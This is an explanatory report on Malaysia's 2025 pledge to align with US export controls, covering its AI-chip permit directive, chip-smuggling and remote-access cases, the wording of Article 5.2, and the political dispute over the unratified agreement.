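# Malaysia's pledge to align with US export controls in the October 2025 trade agreement

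## AI chips in Malaysia and the permit rule of July 2025

On 26 October 2025, at the ASEAN summit in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. The agreement mainly covers tariffs and market access, but in Article 5.2 Malaysia also pledged to align its rules with US export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. Some export controls are multilateral, meaning that several states have agreed on them, but the US set its limits on advanced AI chips unilaterally. These limits are especially important to Malaysia because it has built a large data-centre industry since 2020, and much of that industry runs on Nvidia chips that the US does not allow the company to sell to China.

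On 14 July 2025, about three months before Malaysia signed the trade agreement, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit to leave the country or pass through it. The announcement followed months of reports that Chinese companies were using Malaysia to get around US export controls. How much the pledge added depends on what the permit rule already covered.

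### How US export controls follow a chip

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American export rules. Unlike ordinary customs law, these rules still apply to goods after they leave the country. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg names three acts that can need a licence: exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. If a distributor ships a server from California to a buyer in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends the server on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, and US law applies even if no American is involved. If the buyer sells it to another company in Johor, that is a transfer within the country, which can also need a licence, depending on who the new owner is. The rules can also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Nvidia's most advanced chips come mostly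 from factories in Taiwan, and the US rules apply to them because their design and manufacture rely on American technology.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and persons who may not receive controlled US goods without a licence, whatever country they are in. The US has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2023 it added more than 40 other countries, partly out of concern about smuggling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025). Malaysia was not one of them. The 2023 rules also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, so a Chinese firm could not simply buy the chips through a Malaysian branch, although a Malaysian or Singaporean firm could buy them.

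In 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would have presumed in favour of each application until a country had used up a fixed allocation, and refused after that. The rule exempted eighteen allies, but not Malaysia. It also made exceptions for small quantities and for data-centre companies that BIS had vetted in advance.

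Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Biden-era AI diffusion rule. Two days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security promised a replacement in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and told its enforcement officials to ignore the old rule in the meantime. The rule's text stayed in the regulations, as the law firm Willkie pointed out in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), so a licence requirement for Malaysia remained on paper. In practice, a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia could order advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence, provided that it was not on the Entity List and did not plan to pass the chips on to a prohibited recipient.

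### The data centres and their tenants

Buyers were ordering many AI chips as Malaysia's data centres expanded. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by AMRO, the body that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, puts the country's operating capacity in 2024 at about 505 megawatts (the industry measures size by power consumption). Johor had 397 of those megawatts in 12 data centres, up from almost nothing in 2020. The older cluster around Kuala Lumpur had three times as many sites but about a quarter of Johor's capacity. By the end of 2025 the national total was between 860 and 1,000 megawatts, and AMRO expects 3,000 to 4,000 by 2029. The property firm Jones Lang LaSalle puts the end-2025 total at 1,025 megawatts and expects it to double within a year, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026). Some published figures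 are much higher because they include projects that have not been built yet, such as the 5.8 gigawatts for Johor alone in w.media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*.

AMRO attributes the boom to cheap electricity, plentiful water, few earthquakes, and a Singaporean ban on large new data centres from 2019 to 2022 that pushed demand across the border. It also cites the technological split between the US and China, which made Malaysia attractive to both as neutral ground.

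Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* names ByteDance and Tencent from China, and Microsoft and Oracle from the US, among the companies present in Johor. It is harder to determine how much of the capacity serves Chinese customers, because Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose their end users. The best available figure is a rough industry estimate from November 2026, reported by Teoh (2026) in the Straits Times article *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, of about half of 1.4 gigawatts. This estimate covers all computing, not only AI. Teoh also reports that Nvidia has its cloud partners cap their Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer, which suggests that Chinese demand is more than marginal.

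### Smuggling and remote access before the permit rule

By mid-2025 Malaysia faced two different complaints about AI chips, which press coverage often conflated. The first was diversion, in which someone buys chips for use in Malaysia and then ships them to China. US law forbids this without a licence. The second was remote access, in which the chips stay in a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese company uses them over a network or sends staff to use them there. This practice was largely lawful in 2025.

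The main evidence for diversion came from a criminal case in Singapore. It began with an anonymous tip-off about servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, that had gone to Malaysia and perhaps further, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud on 27 February 2025, and two weeks later they told the court that the transactions came to US$390 million, or RM1.7 billion (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*, 2025). In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. She and two colleagues allegedly told the server maker Dell that Aperia would be the end user when it would not, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).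 Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. In July 2026 prosecutors brought nine more charges against Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, and also charged three companies. The suppliers allegedly deceived now included Super Micro and Asus. Wei and the companies were contesting all the charges, and the cases were still pending at the time of Alkhatib's report, *Nvidia chips case* (2026).

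The charges allege that the defendants lied to suppliers. Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce other countries' export controls, which may be why prosecutors charged fraud. A conviction would not establish that any chips reached China. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) says the Singaporean government stated that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that it did not know their final destination. Local media reported the link to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose R1 model had startled investors that January.

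Huang and Lin (2025) describe a case of remote access in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Before leaving, the team had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be difficult abroad. They flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the trained model's parameters.

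The company had used the same data centre the year before through a Singaporean subsidiary. After Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to come back as a Malaysian entity, which both thought might draw less attention. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Huang and Lin's sources were people involved in the operation and a corporate registry document for the entity. They do not name the company, so outsiders can check little of this, but the account is specific and the Malaysian government did not deny it.

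Huang and Lin found that it was unclear whether any of this was illegal, because of the layers of intermediaries between chip maker and user. In guidance published in May 2025, BIS had warned of "potential consequences" if US chips were used to train Chinese models, but the guidance was not a ban. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told the reporters that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule could have led to conditions barring Chinese companies from such access.

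MITI first responded on 18 June 2025, saying it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. If the servers were not controlled goods, it is unclear which Malaysian law someone would break by shipping them to China. Beijing said it opposed any attempt to coerce other countries into restricting their cooperation with China.

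Trade data added to the suspicion. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, according to Taiwanese figures that Huang and Lin cite. These imports do not prove smuggling, because a country that is doubling its data-centre capacity would import a lot of chips anyway.

On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Its anonymous sources said the draft could still change. According to the version carried by Free Malaysia Today, the rule would let companies headquartered in the US and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping without a licence for some months, and would include exemptions to protect the chip-packaging plants that many semiconductor firms run in the region. The draft did not settle the security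 conditions for US chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said that there was "no evidence" of diversion. The report shows that American officials were worried about diversion, but it does not establish that diversion was happening. No licence rule for Malaysia followed until November 2026.

### The permit rule, step by step

Ten days after the Bloomberg report, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) applied section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 to advanced AI chips. The Act controls the export, transshipment and transit of goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, mostly by requiring permits for items on a strategic list. Section 12 is a catch-all control that covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects that someone will misuse them.

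The first step for an exporter is to find out whether the chip counts. The directive uses two measures. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

*total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)*

The factor of 2 is there because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually include it in their advertised speeds already, so one can normally take the number on the datasheet and multiply by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, counting only circuits with modern, non-planar transistors. It is there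 to catch smaller chips that a buyer could gang together. A chip falls under the directive if it meets any one of these conditions:

| Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 with a rated speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores 4,992, just enough to be covered. Its successor, the H100, scores more than three times as much. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, which exempts many gaming cards. Servers and circuit boards that contain a covered chip are covered too. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the main category mirrors the corresponding entry in the US regulations, so Malaysia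 had copied the US definition of covered chips three months before it pledged to align with US export controls.

Anyone who intends to export a covered chip, or to move it through Malaysia, must notify MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that it is meant for a "restricted activity". MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* supplies the form, on which the applicant gives the chip's model and country of origin, the end user and end use, whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions, and the route. The guideline also lists red flags for exporters to look for first, including shell companies as buyers, newly founded firms with large orders, and orders for more chips than a data centre could plausibly need. The notice requirement also applies in Malaysia's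 free trade zones.

The secretariat then decides whether the shipment may go ahead and whether it needs a permit. A permit application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification. This may be the most consequential requirement in the directive, because an exporter sending a US chip to China would need the American licence before MITI could grant the Malaysian permit. A US refusal would therefore, in effect, block the shipment in Malaysia too.

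Failure to comply is a crime. An individual who acts knowingly faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximum penalties are halved if there was no intent or knowledge. The RM20 million maximum is a little over 1% of the value of the transactions in the Singapore case.

### What the rule leaves out

The difficulty is the term "restricted activity", which the Act defines as activity that supports the development, production, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in it. Training a chatbot in China does not meet that definition. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim, concludes that on a plain reading an exporter with no reason to suspect a weapons use does not have to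 notify anyone. Baker McKenzie also questioned how far the directive would apply to sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

MITI has described its own rule more broadly than that. In its announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the ministry said that "all" exports, transshipments and transits of such chips now needed a permit. The directive does not go that far, but it applies to chips from any country. The guideline is broader than the directive but narrower than the announcement. Under it, exporters are to submit the form whenever a chip meets the technical specification or they cannot tell whether it does, and suspicion is not a condition.

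A cautious company will follow the broadest version of the rule and file every time. A smuggler could argue that only the Act's narrower wording applies. That would be a decent argument, because the offence is a breach of section 12 and a press statement cannot extend a statute. MITI could have removed the doubt by putting the chips on the strategic items list, where no suspicion is necessary. In July 2025 it said it was reviewing that option and called the directive a way to close gaps in the meantime. It kept the weapons test when it updated the directive in December 2025.

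The directive is also limited to chips leaving Malaysia or passing through it. Importing them needs no permit. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that MITI confirmed this in a November 2026 statement. The directive does not cover remote access either. The engineers with the suitcases could have made the same trip in August 2025 without any new paperwork, since the servers never moved and the engineers took home data.

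Malaysia's control on exports is also weaker because chips can be imported without a permit. An authority that does not know which chips came in, or who has them, will struggle to notice when some go missing. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged this problem in parliament on 1 December 2026. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him asking how Malaysia could enforce anything "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

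### The record since July 2025

It is unclear how many permits MITI has granted or refused under the directive, or whether anyone has been charged under it. The clearest official record of the measure is Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, whose members report their trade restrictions to one another. The entry in the WTO (2026) database, dated 17 July 2026, describes the measure as non-automatic export licensing, which means the authorities can refuse a permit. It still refers to the chips as "unlisted" goods, so the review had not added them to the strategic items list a year after the directive.

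Malaysia justified the rule under the exceptions in world trade law for security and for the protection of life and health, and under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. The entry does not mention US export controls. This omission fits the legal basis of the directive, and it also let Malaysia present the rule as fulfilling a multilateral duty, although everyone in the trade understood it as a response to Washington.

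The first public test came in November 2026, over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia's deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of whether chips that entered or passed through Malaysia had been re-exported, and whether those shipments had complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). MITI was working on this with the Customs Department (The Star, 2026, *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia*). The permit rule had by then been in force for sixteen months, but permit files are of little help in finding exporters who never applied.

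## What Malaysia signed on 26 October 2025

The agreement was mainly a tariff deal. The US agreed to keep its "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods at 19%, on top of ordinary duties, and to exempt a list of products from it. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* puts that list at 1,711 tariff lines, or about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the US. Without the agreement, the rate would have returned to the original 24% or higher, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

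In return, Malaysia agreed to cut or abolish import duties on most American goods, to accept American standards for products such as cars and medical devices, and to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the US over ten years. The White House's *Joint Statement on United States-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) also lists purchases, including 30 aircraft, up to $3.4 billion of liquefied natural gas a year, and $150 billion of semiconductors, aerospace components and data-centre equipment. The security commitments, including the alignment pledge, are in Section 5 of the agreement.

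### Article 5.2, paragraph by paragraph

Article 5.2 has the same wording in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and in the Malaysian government's published version, MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*.

Its first paragraph contains three duties. One requires Malaysia to cooperate with the US to regulate trade in sensitive technologies through existing multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. This duty adds little, since Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act already serves much the same purpose.

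Malaysia must also "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". This was a real change, because Malaysia's own controls rest on United Nations sanctions and non-proliferation duties. The agreement does not define "align", which could mean copying the American rules into Malaysian law or only having Malaysian rules produce similar results. Because the pledge covers "all" unilateral controls, it extends well beyond chips and includes those against countries such as Cuba and Iran as well as China.

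The last duty is to ensure that Malaysian companies do not "backfill or undermine these controls". A company backfills when it replaces an American supplier that US rules have forced out. Suppose BIS stops an American firm from selling chip-testing machines to a Chinese factory, and a company in Penang then sells the factory similar machines of its own design. If those machines contain no American technology, US law may not apply to them. The backfill duty would still require Malaysia to stop the sale, which BIS could not easily do by itself.

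Malaysia must carry out all three duties "through its domestic regulatory process". This means at least that American rules do not automatically become Malaysian law. Malaysia chooses between a statute, a ministerial order and a directive, its own officials issue the permits, and its own courts try offenders. The phrase is harder to read as letting Malaysia choose whether to align at all. Where the drafters wanted Malaysian law to limit a duty, they used different words, such as "in accordance with its domestic laws and regulations" in Article 5.3. MITI maintains that any implementation of Article 5.2 is subject to Malaysian law. That is a fair description of the procedure, but under general treaty law a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty that is in force.

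Paragraph 2 makes a softer commitment on dealings between Malaysian nationals and parties on the US Entity List or two sanctions lists kept by the US Treasury. Malaysia must cooperate "with a view to restricting" such dealings, consistently with its domestic law, but it does not promise to achieve that result. Existing Malaysian law provides little basis for such restrictions. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a guide to sanctions and export controls by the Malaysian law firm Halim Hong & Quek, explains that dealing with a party is not an offence in Malaysia merely because that party is on a foreign sanctions list.

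The two paragraphs overlap because the Entity List is a unilateral US export control. Under paragraph 1 Malaysia "shall" align with it, but under paragraph 2 Malaysia need only cooperate. One way to reconcile them is to apply paragraph 1 to goods that the Entity List controls, such as Nvidia servers, and paragraph 2 to anything else a Malaysian company might trade with a listed party, such as palm oil.

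Malaysia's weakest commitment is on investment. Paragraph 3 requires it to "explore" a mechanism for reviewing incoming investment for security risks, so it could comply by producing a study that recommends against one. Malaysia must also cooperate with the US on investment security more generally.

In return, under paragraph 4, the US "may" take Malaysia's cooperation on shared security issues into account when it administers its export controls and investment reviews. The US alone determines whether Malaysia is cooperating, and it does not have to act even if it finds that Malaysia is. Malaysia did not obtain a licence exemption for AI chips or a promise of one.

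### The export-control article in the annex

The articles of the agreement do not mention AI chips. The closest reference is in the annexes, which Article 7.6 makes an integral part of the agreement. According to the White House's *Tariff Schedule of Malaysia* (2025), which contains the annexes, multinationals in Malaysia would buy an estimated $43.5 billion of data-centre equipment from American companies between 2025 and 2029. The equipment includes servers with graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

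Annex III matters more for the pledge. Its Article 5.3, headed "Export Controls", is separate from Article 5.3 of the main agreement. Under the annex, Malaysia must restrict the unauthorised export, re-export and transfer within the country of any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. An exporter can proceed only by presenting a BIS authorisation or showing that the item does not need one. Advanced Nvidia chips are subject to those regulations, so the annex covers them without naming them.

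Malaysia was already doing something close to this for AI chips, since MITI asks for a re-export licence from the country of origin. The annex would extend that check to every item covered by US export controls, and to chips transferred within Malaysia as well as those leaving it. The July directive's main gap was that it depended on someone suspecting a weapons use, and the annex does not.

Malaysia must also screen and share customs and transaction data on US-controlled items, so that American authorities can identify suspicious deals. The accuracy of customs data depends on what exporters declare. In June 2026, according to Halim Hong & Quek, Malaysian customs officers intercepted 72 servers with AI chips worth about RM52.9 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The exporter had reportedly declared them as "computer components" and meant to re-export them without a permit. An American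 record of who had bought the servers might have helped, but the US promised only to cooperate "as appropriate", and the annex does not specifically require it to share such records.

The annex also commits Malaysia to support more resources for enforcement, stronger civil and criminal penalties, and joint investigations with the US where appropriate.

Neither Article 5.2 nor the annex mentions remote access. The annex's licence check applies only to items that someone ships or hands over. The US could argue that a Malaysian data centre "undermines" its controls by renting chips to a Chinese AI company. That argument would have been weak in October 2025, when US rules largely allowed the practice.

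The agreement's articles do not mention AI chips, but the Section 5 negotiations dealt with controls on their export, according to Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, Malaysia's trade minister at the time. He said Malaysia's contribution was the permit rule of July 2025 (The Sun, *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal*).

### Which controls are "in force"

Article 5.2 leaves open whether Malaysia promised to follow the US export controls in force at signature or those in force at any given time. The November 2026 rule, for instance, comes under the pledge only if the pledge covers later controls.

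The best argument for a fixed date is that other articles refer explicitly to the future and Article 5.2 does not. Article 2.12 refers to border measures that the US "may adopt in the future", and Article 2.7 to services commitments that Malaysia "hereafter makes" to other countries. Article 2.12 also requires Malaysia only to "endeavor to align" with future American measures, so it would be strange for Malaysia to have made a much firmer promise about future export controls without any mention of the future. However, Article 2.12 concerns measures such as a border-adjusted tax, which the US did not yet have, so the drafters could hardly have described them as being in force.

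Article 5.2 gives no date, which is the first argument for reading it as covering US export controls as they change. A drafter who wanted to freeze the list would normally have written "in force on the date of signature". Freezing it would also have odd results, because export controls change often. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. That rule was in force when Malaysia signed, but BIS suspended it for a year about two weeks later. On the fixed reading, Malaysia would have promised to align with a rule the US had stopped applying. The AI Diffusion Rule, which still existed on paper in October 2025, raises a similar problem.

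For goods under American jurisdiction, AI chips included, the annex probably means that Malaysia's duty follows the American rules as they change. An exporter must show a BIS authorisation or show that none is necessary, which can only be judged under the rules BIS is applying on the day of the shipment. The fixed reading is more plausible for goods that US law does not cover, because the backfill duty would otherwise give Washington an open-ended say over what Malaysian companies may sell.

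### Import restrictions and duty evasion

Article 5.1 drew more attention in Malaysia than Article 5.2, and people often confused the two. Article 5.1 concerns American restrictions on imports from third countries. For example, if the US put a tariff on Chinese solar panels and considered the tariff relevant to its economic or national security, it could notify Malaysia. Malaysia would then have to adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree with the US on a timeline for doing so. The stated purpose is to address a shared economic or national security concern.

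A defence of the agreement published by ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, argues that the requirements of a shared concern and a mutually acceptable timeline leave Malaysia its discretion. This is a reasonable argument about Article 5.1, although a country that has to agree on a timeline has more or less accepted that it will act. The argument does not apply to export controls, because the alignment pledge does not depend on any notification, timeline or shared concern. MITI's *ART Sovereignty and Due Process* (2025) states that Articles 5.1 and 5.2 both apply only where there are shared concerns, but the first paragraph of Article 5.2 contains no such condition.

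A commentator in the Malay Mail (2025) looks to Article 7.1 for the missing safeguard. In that article, both countries recognise their rights under the World Trade Organization's agreements, including the right to protect essential security. Those rights allow a country to restrict trade that it would otherwise have to keep open. They would help Malaysia defend an export ban against a complaint from China, but they would be much less useful if Malaysia wanted to avoid imposing the ban.

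Article 5.3 of the main agreement covers tariff evasion. It requires Malaysia to combat "transshipment and other practices" that avoid American duties, as when an exporter ships Chinese furniture to the US through a Malaysian port and labels it Malaysian to get the lower tariff. The AI chips at issue under Article 5.2 are going to China, so no American duty is involved.

### Cambodia's version

Cambodia signed its own agreement with the US on the same day. The text, in the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia*, has the same structure as Malaysia's, but Cambodia has to align only with "relevant" US export controls, and only case by case when the US asks. Its export-control annex, in the White House's *Annex 1* (2025), is much closer to Malaysia's.

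| | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align with relevant controls, case by case, on US request |
| Domestic process | Acts through its own regulatory process | No such wording |
| Parties on US lists | Cooperate, consistently with domestic law | Cooperate, but only on parties from third countries |
| Items under US rules | Require BIS authorisation or proof that none is needed | Same |
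| Customs data | Screen and share the data | Screen the data and share the suspicious transactions |
| End-use checks | Not mentioned | Cooperate with the US |
| US import restrictions on third countries | Equivalent measure or an agreed timeline | Similar measures that respect Cambodia's sovereign interests |

The US accepted a narrower clause with Cambodia, so "all" in Malaysia's text is hard to dismiss as loose drafting. MITI attributes the differences between the two agreements to Cambodia's status as a least developed country. That may explain the tariff terms, but Malaysia's chip industry and data centres seem a likelier reason for the difference in export controls, since Cambodia has far less that Washington would want to control. The two commitments differ less in practice than in the wording of the articles, because both countries agreed to check for BIS authorisation on goods subject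 to US rules.

### How Washington summarised the pledge

The official summaries do not mention Malaysia's promise to align with US export controls. The White House joint statement describes the two countries as "cooperating on investment security and export controls". *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the Office of the US Trade Representative, uses almost the same phrase. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Peace and Prosperity in Malaysia* (2025) omits export controls and concentrates on purchases and market access.

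These summaries do not amend the agreement's text, and they are poor evidence that the US itself understood the clause as a promise to cooperate, though a Malaysian official could cite them for that. USTR's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* also uses the phrase "cooperating on export controls" for Cambodia's weaker clause, so the phrase seems to have been a stock heading.

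### Remedies, exit and entry into force

The agreement does not set up a court or arbitration panel that could settle what "align" or "in force" means. Under Article 7.4, a government that considers the other to be in breach may review the agreement's terms and take action under its domestic law. It should first seek consultations in good faith, but only "when practicable". The same article leaves both countries free to impose extra tariffs to protect their economic or national security, even without a breach.

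These rights are formally equal, but in practice they favour the US, which according to MITI is Malaysia's largest export market and bought RM198.65 billion of its goods in 2024. If the two governments disagreed about a new chip control, the US could back its interpretation with the threat of a tariff.

Article 7.3 lets Malaysia request reasonable modifications to any provision, which the US must consider in good faith but need not accept. Article 7.5 lets either country end the agreement without giving a reason, effective 180 days after written notice.

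None of these duties applies until the agreement enters into force. USTR called it "legally binding" when announcing the signature, but under Article 7.2 it takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia would have more time to meet some commitments, such as two years to ban imports made with forced labour, but it would have to comply with the alignment pledge from the first day. In the joint statement, the two countries expected to deal with the formalities "in the coming weeks", but Malaysia never ratified the agreement. A US court ruling on 20 February 2026 then removed the legal basis for the 19% tariff.

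## The dispute in Malaysia and the unratified agreement

Malaysian politicians began attacking the agreement within two days of the signing. Most objected to Article 5.1, which covers import restrictions against third countries. The government had a reasonable defence of that article, but then used much the same defence for the alignment pledge in Article 5.2, where the wording gives it less support.

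### Neutrality and "shared concerns"

Azmin Ali, a former trade minister and the secretary-general of the opposition coalition Perikatan Nasional, called Article 5.1 the "most damaging clause" in the agreement. He said that if Washington blocked imports from China or Russia, Malaysia would have to do the same even if it hurt the economy, and that investors who valued Malaysia's neutrality would leave. Hassan Karim, an MP from PKR, the party of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that the deal was "an act of surrender". Tengku Zafrul, then the trade minister, replied on 29 October 2025 that the agreement only required Malaysia to discuss such measures with the US and to act "if necessary", under its own laws and on problems that both countries shared. The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns* (2025) reports all three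 statements.

Azmin overstated Article 5.1, which does require a shared concern, though this requirement may offer Malaysia only limited protection. Yin Shao Loong's *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (2025), written for the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, argues that Malaysia would have to show the US that it did not share the concern. The US could respond by citing records of the negotiations, or the defence memorandum that the two countries signed soon afterwards. If that failed, it could threaten to end the agreement and bring back the 25% tariff.

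Azmin's complaint fits Article 5.2 better, because the alignment pledge does not depend on a shared concern.

MITI addressed Article 5.2 in its frequently asked questions, updated on 3 November 2025. According to MITI, the article "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate in controlling trade in sensitive technology and goods. Any implementation remains subject to Malaysian law, and Malaysia already has the Strategic Trade Act for this purpose. The answer leaves out the new duties to align with US controls and to prevent backfilling.

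*Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (The Vibes, 2025) reports that on 17 November the ministry defended Articles 5.1 and 5.2 together as "anchored in Malaysian domestic law". The ministry also stressed that Malaysia had not needed to amend any law before signing, which the earlier list of questions had offered as proof that sovereignty was intact. This proves little, because any changes would come when Malaysia carried out the agreement. Yin similarly argues that because a paragraph of Article 5.1 says Malaysia "shall" act "in accordance with its domestic laws and regulations", Malaysia can be expected to create a suitable law if none exists. That argument is at least as strong for Article 5.2.

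The claim that the pledge ends Malaysian non-alignment is harder to settle. Malaysia could still trade with China in everything the US does not restrict, and Article 5.2 does not affect its diplomatic ties. But it would be enforcing one power's unilateral restrictions against another, after years of basing its controls on United Nations decisions. Yin notes that under George W. Bush the US made trade deals with close security partners such as South Korea and Singapore, whereas in the 2025 agreements it sought security alignment from countries generally considered neutral.

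At a meeting on 25 November 2025, Chinese commerce ministry officials told Malaysia that they had "grave concerns" about parts of the agreement, according to the Chinese readout quoted in Bloomberg's *China Demands Malaysia, Cambodia Clarify US Trade Deals* (2025). They asked Malaysia to handle the matter with its long-term national interests in mind. MITI's officials explained the points at issue, but the readout gave no details, so it is unclear whether the Chinese officials heard the same assurance about shared concerns as the Malaysian public.

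### Industrial policy

Yin's other main objection is that the agreement leaves Malaysia less room to develop its own industries. For example, Malaysia cannot require American companies to transfer technology as a condition of doing business there. Yin thinks this ban is less limiting than it looks, because Malaysia can still encourage transfers through joint ventures, research partnerships and local hiring.

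Article 5.3 lets the US end the agreement and restore its tariff if Malaysia signs a new bilateral trade deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". MITI responds that this covers only future deals, that the US must consult first, and that Malaysia's existing agreements are safe. Yin largely agrees about existing agreements, because the upgraded ASEAN–China agreement is arguably neither new nor bilateral. But MITI's response does little to address the worry about deals Malaysia might want to sign later.

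Yin also sees a legal risk in a duty to act against unfair practices by foreign-owned companies in Malaysia. Investors from third countries could sue Malaysia in private arbitration under its more than 70 investment agreements, and these claims can reach billions of dollars. A Chinese data-centre investor might bring a similar claim if Malaysia cut off its business to satisfy Article 5.2, although Malaysia could argue that it acted on security grounds.

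The duty not to backfill may matter more to the chip industry than any of these, but the critics paid it little attention. Yin quotes the alignment pledge but focuses on what Malaysia might get in return, suggesting that cooperation could lead the US to reconsider its limits on AI chips for Malaysia.

### The cost of refusing

Zafrul argued more broadly that Malaysia had no choice but to negotiate. MITI warned of the return of the original tariff and of a separate high tariff on semiconductors, of which Malaysia sold RM56.2 billion to the US in 2024.

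Zafrul's deputy, Liew Chin Tong, said at a public forum on 3 November 2025 that Malaysia had been forced into the talks and that the two sides were not equal partners. Three government MPs, Rafizi Ramli, Wong Chen and Nik Nazmi Nik Ahmad, cited his remarks when they called the agreement "heavily lopsided". In *Statement by Deputy Minister of MITI Liew Chin Tong*, Liew complained that they had quoted him selectively. They disagree less than it seems, since a lopsided deal can still be better than the tariff. Samirul Ariff Othman, a consultant quoted by The Nation Thailand, thought that governments signed because "it is cheaper to sign than to be sanctioned".

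This is a decent argument for signing something in October 2025, though the tariff's legality was already in doubt. A US trade court had ruled the tariff illegal in May, an appeals court had put that ruling on hold, and the case was before the Supreme Court. Yin warned in November that a ruling against the tariffs could void the agreement. Malaysia might have done better to wait, at the risk of a higher tariff for some months. The argument also does not explain why Malaysia accepted a broader export-control clause than Cambodia, which was under similar pressure.

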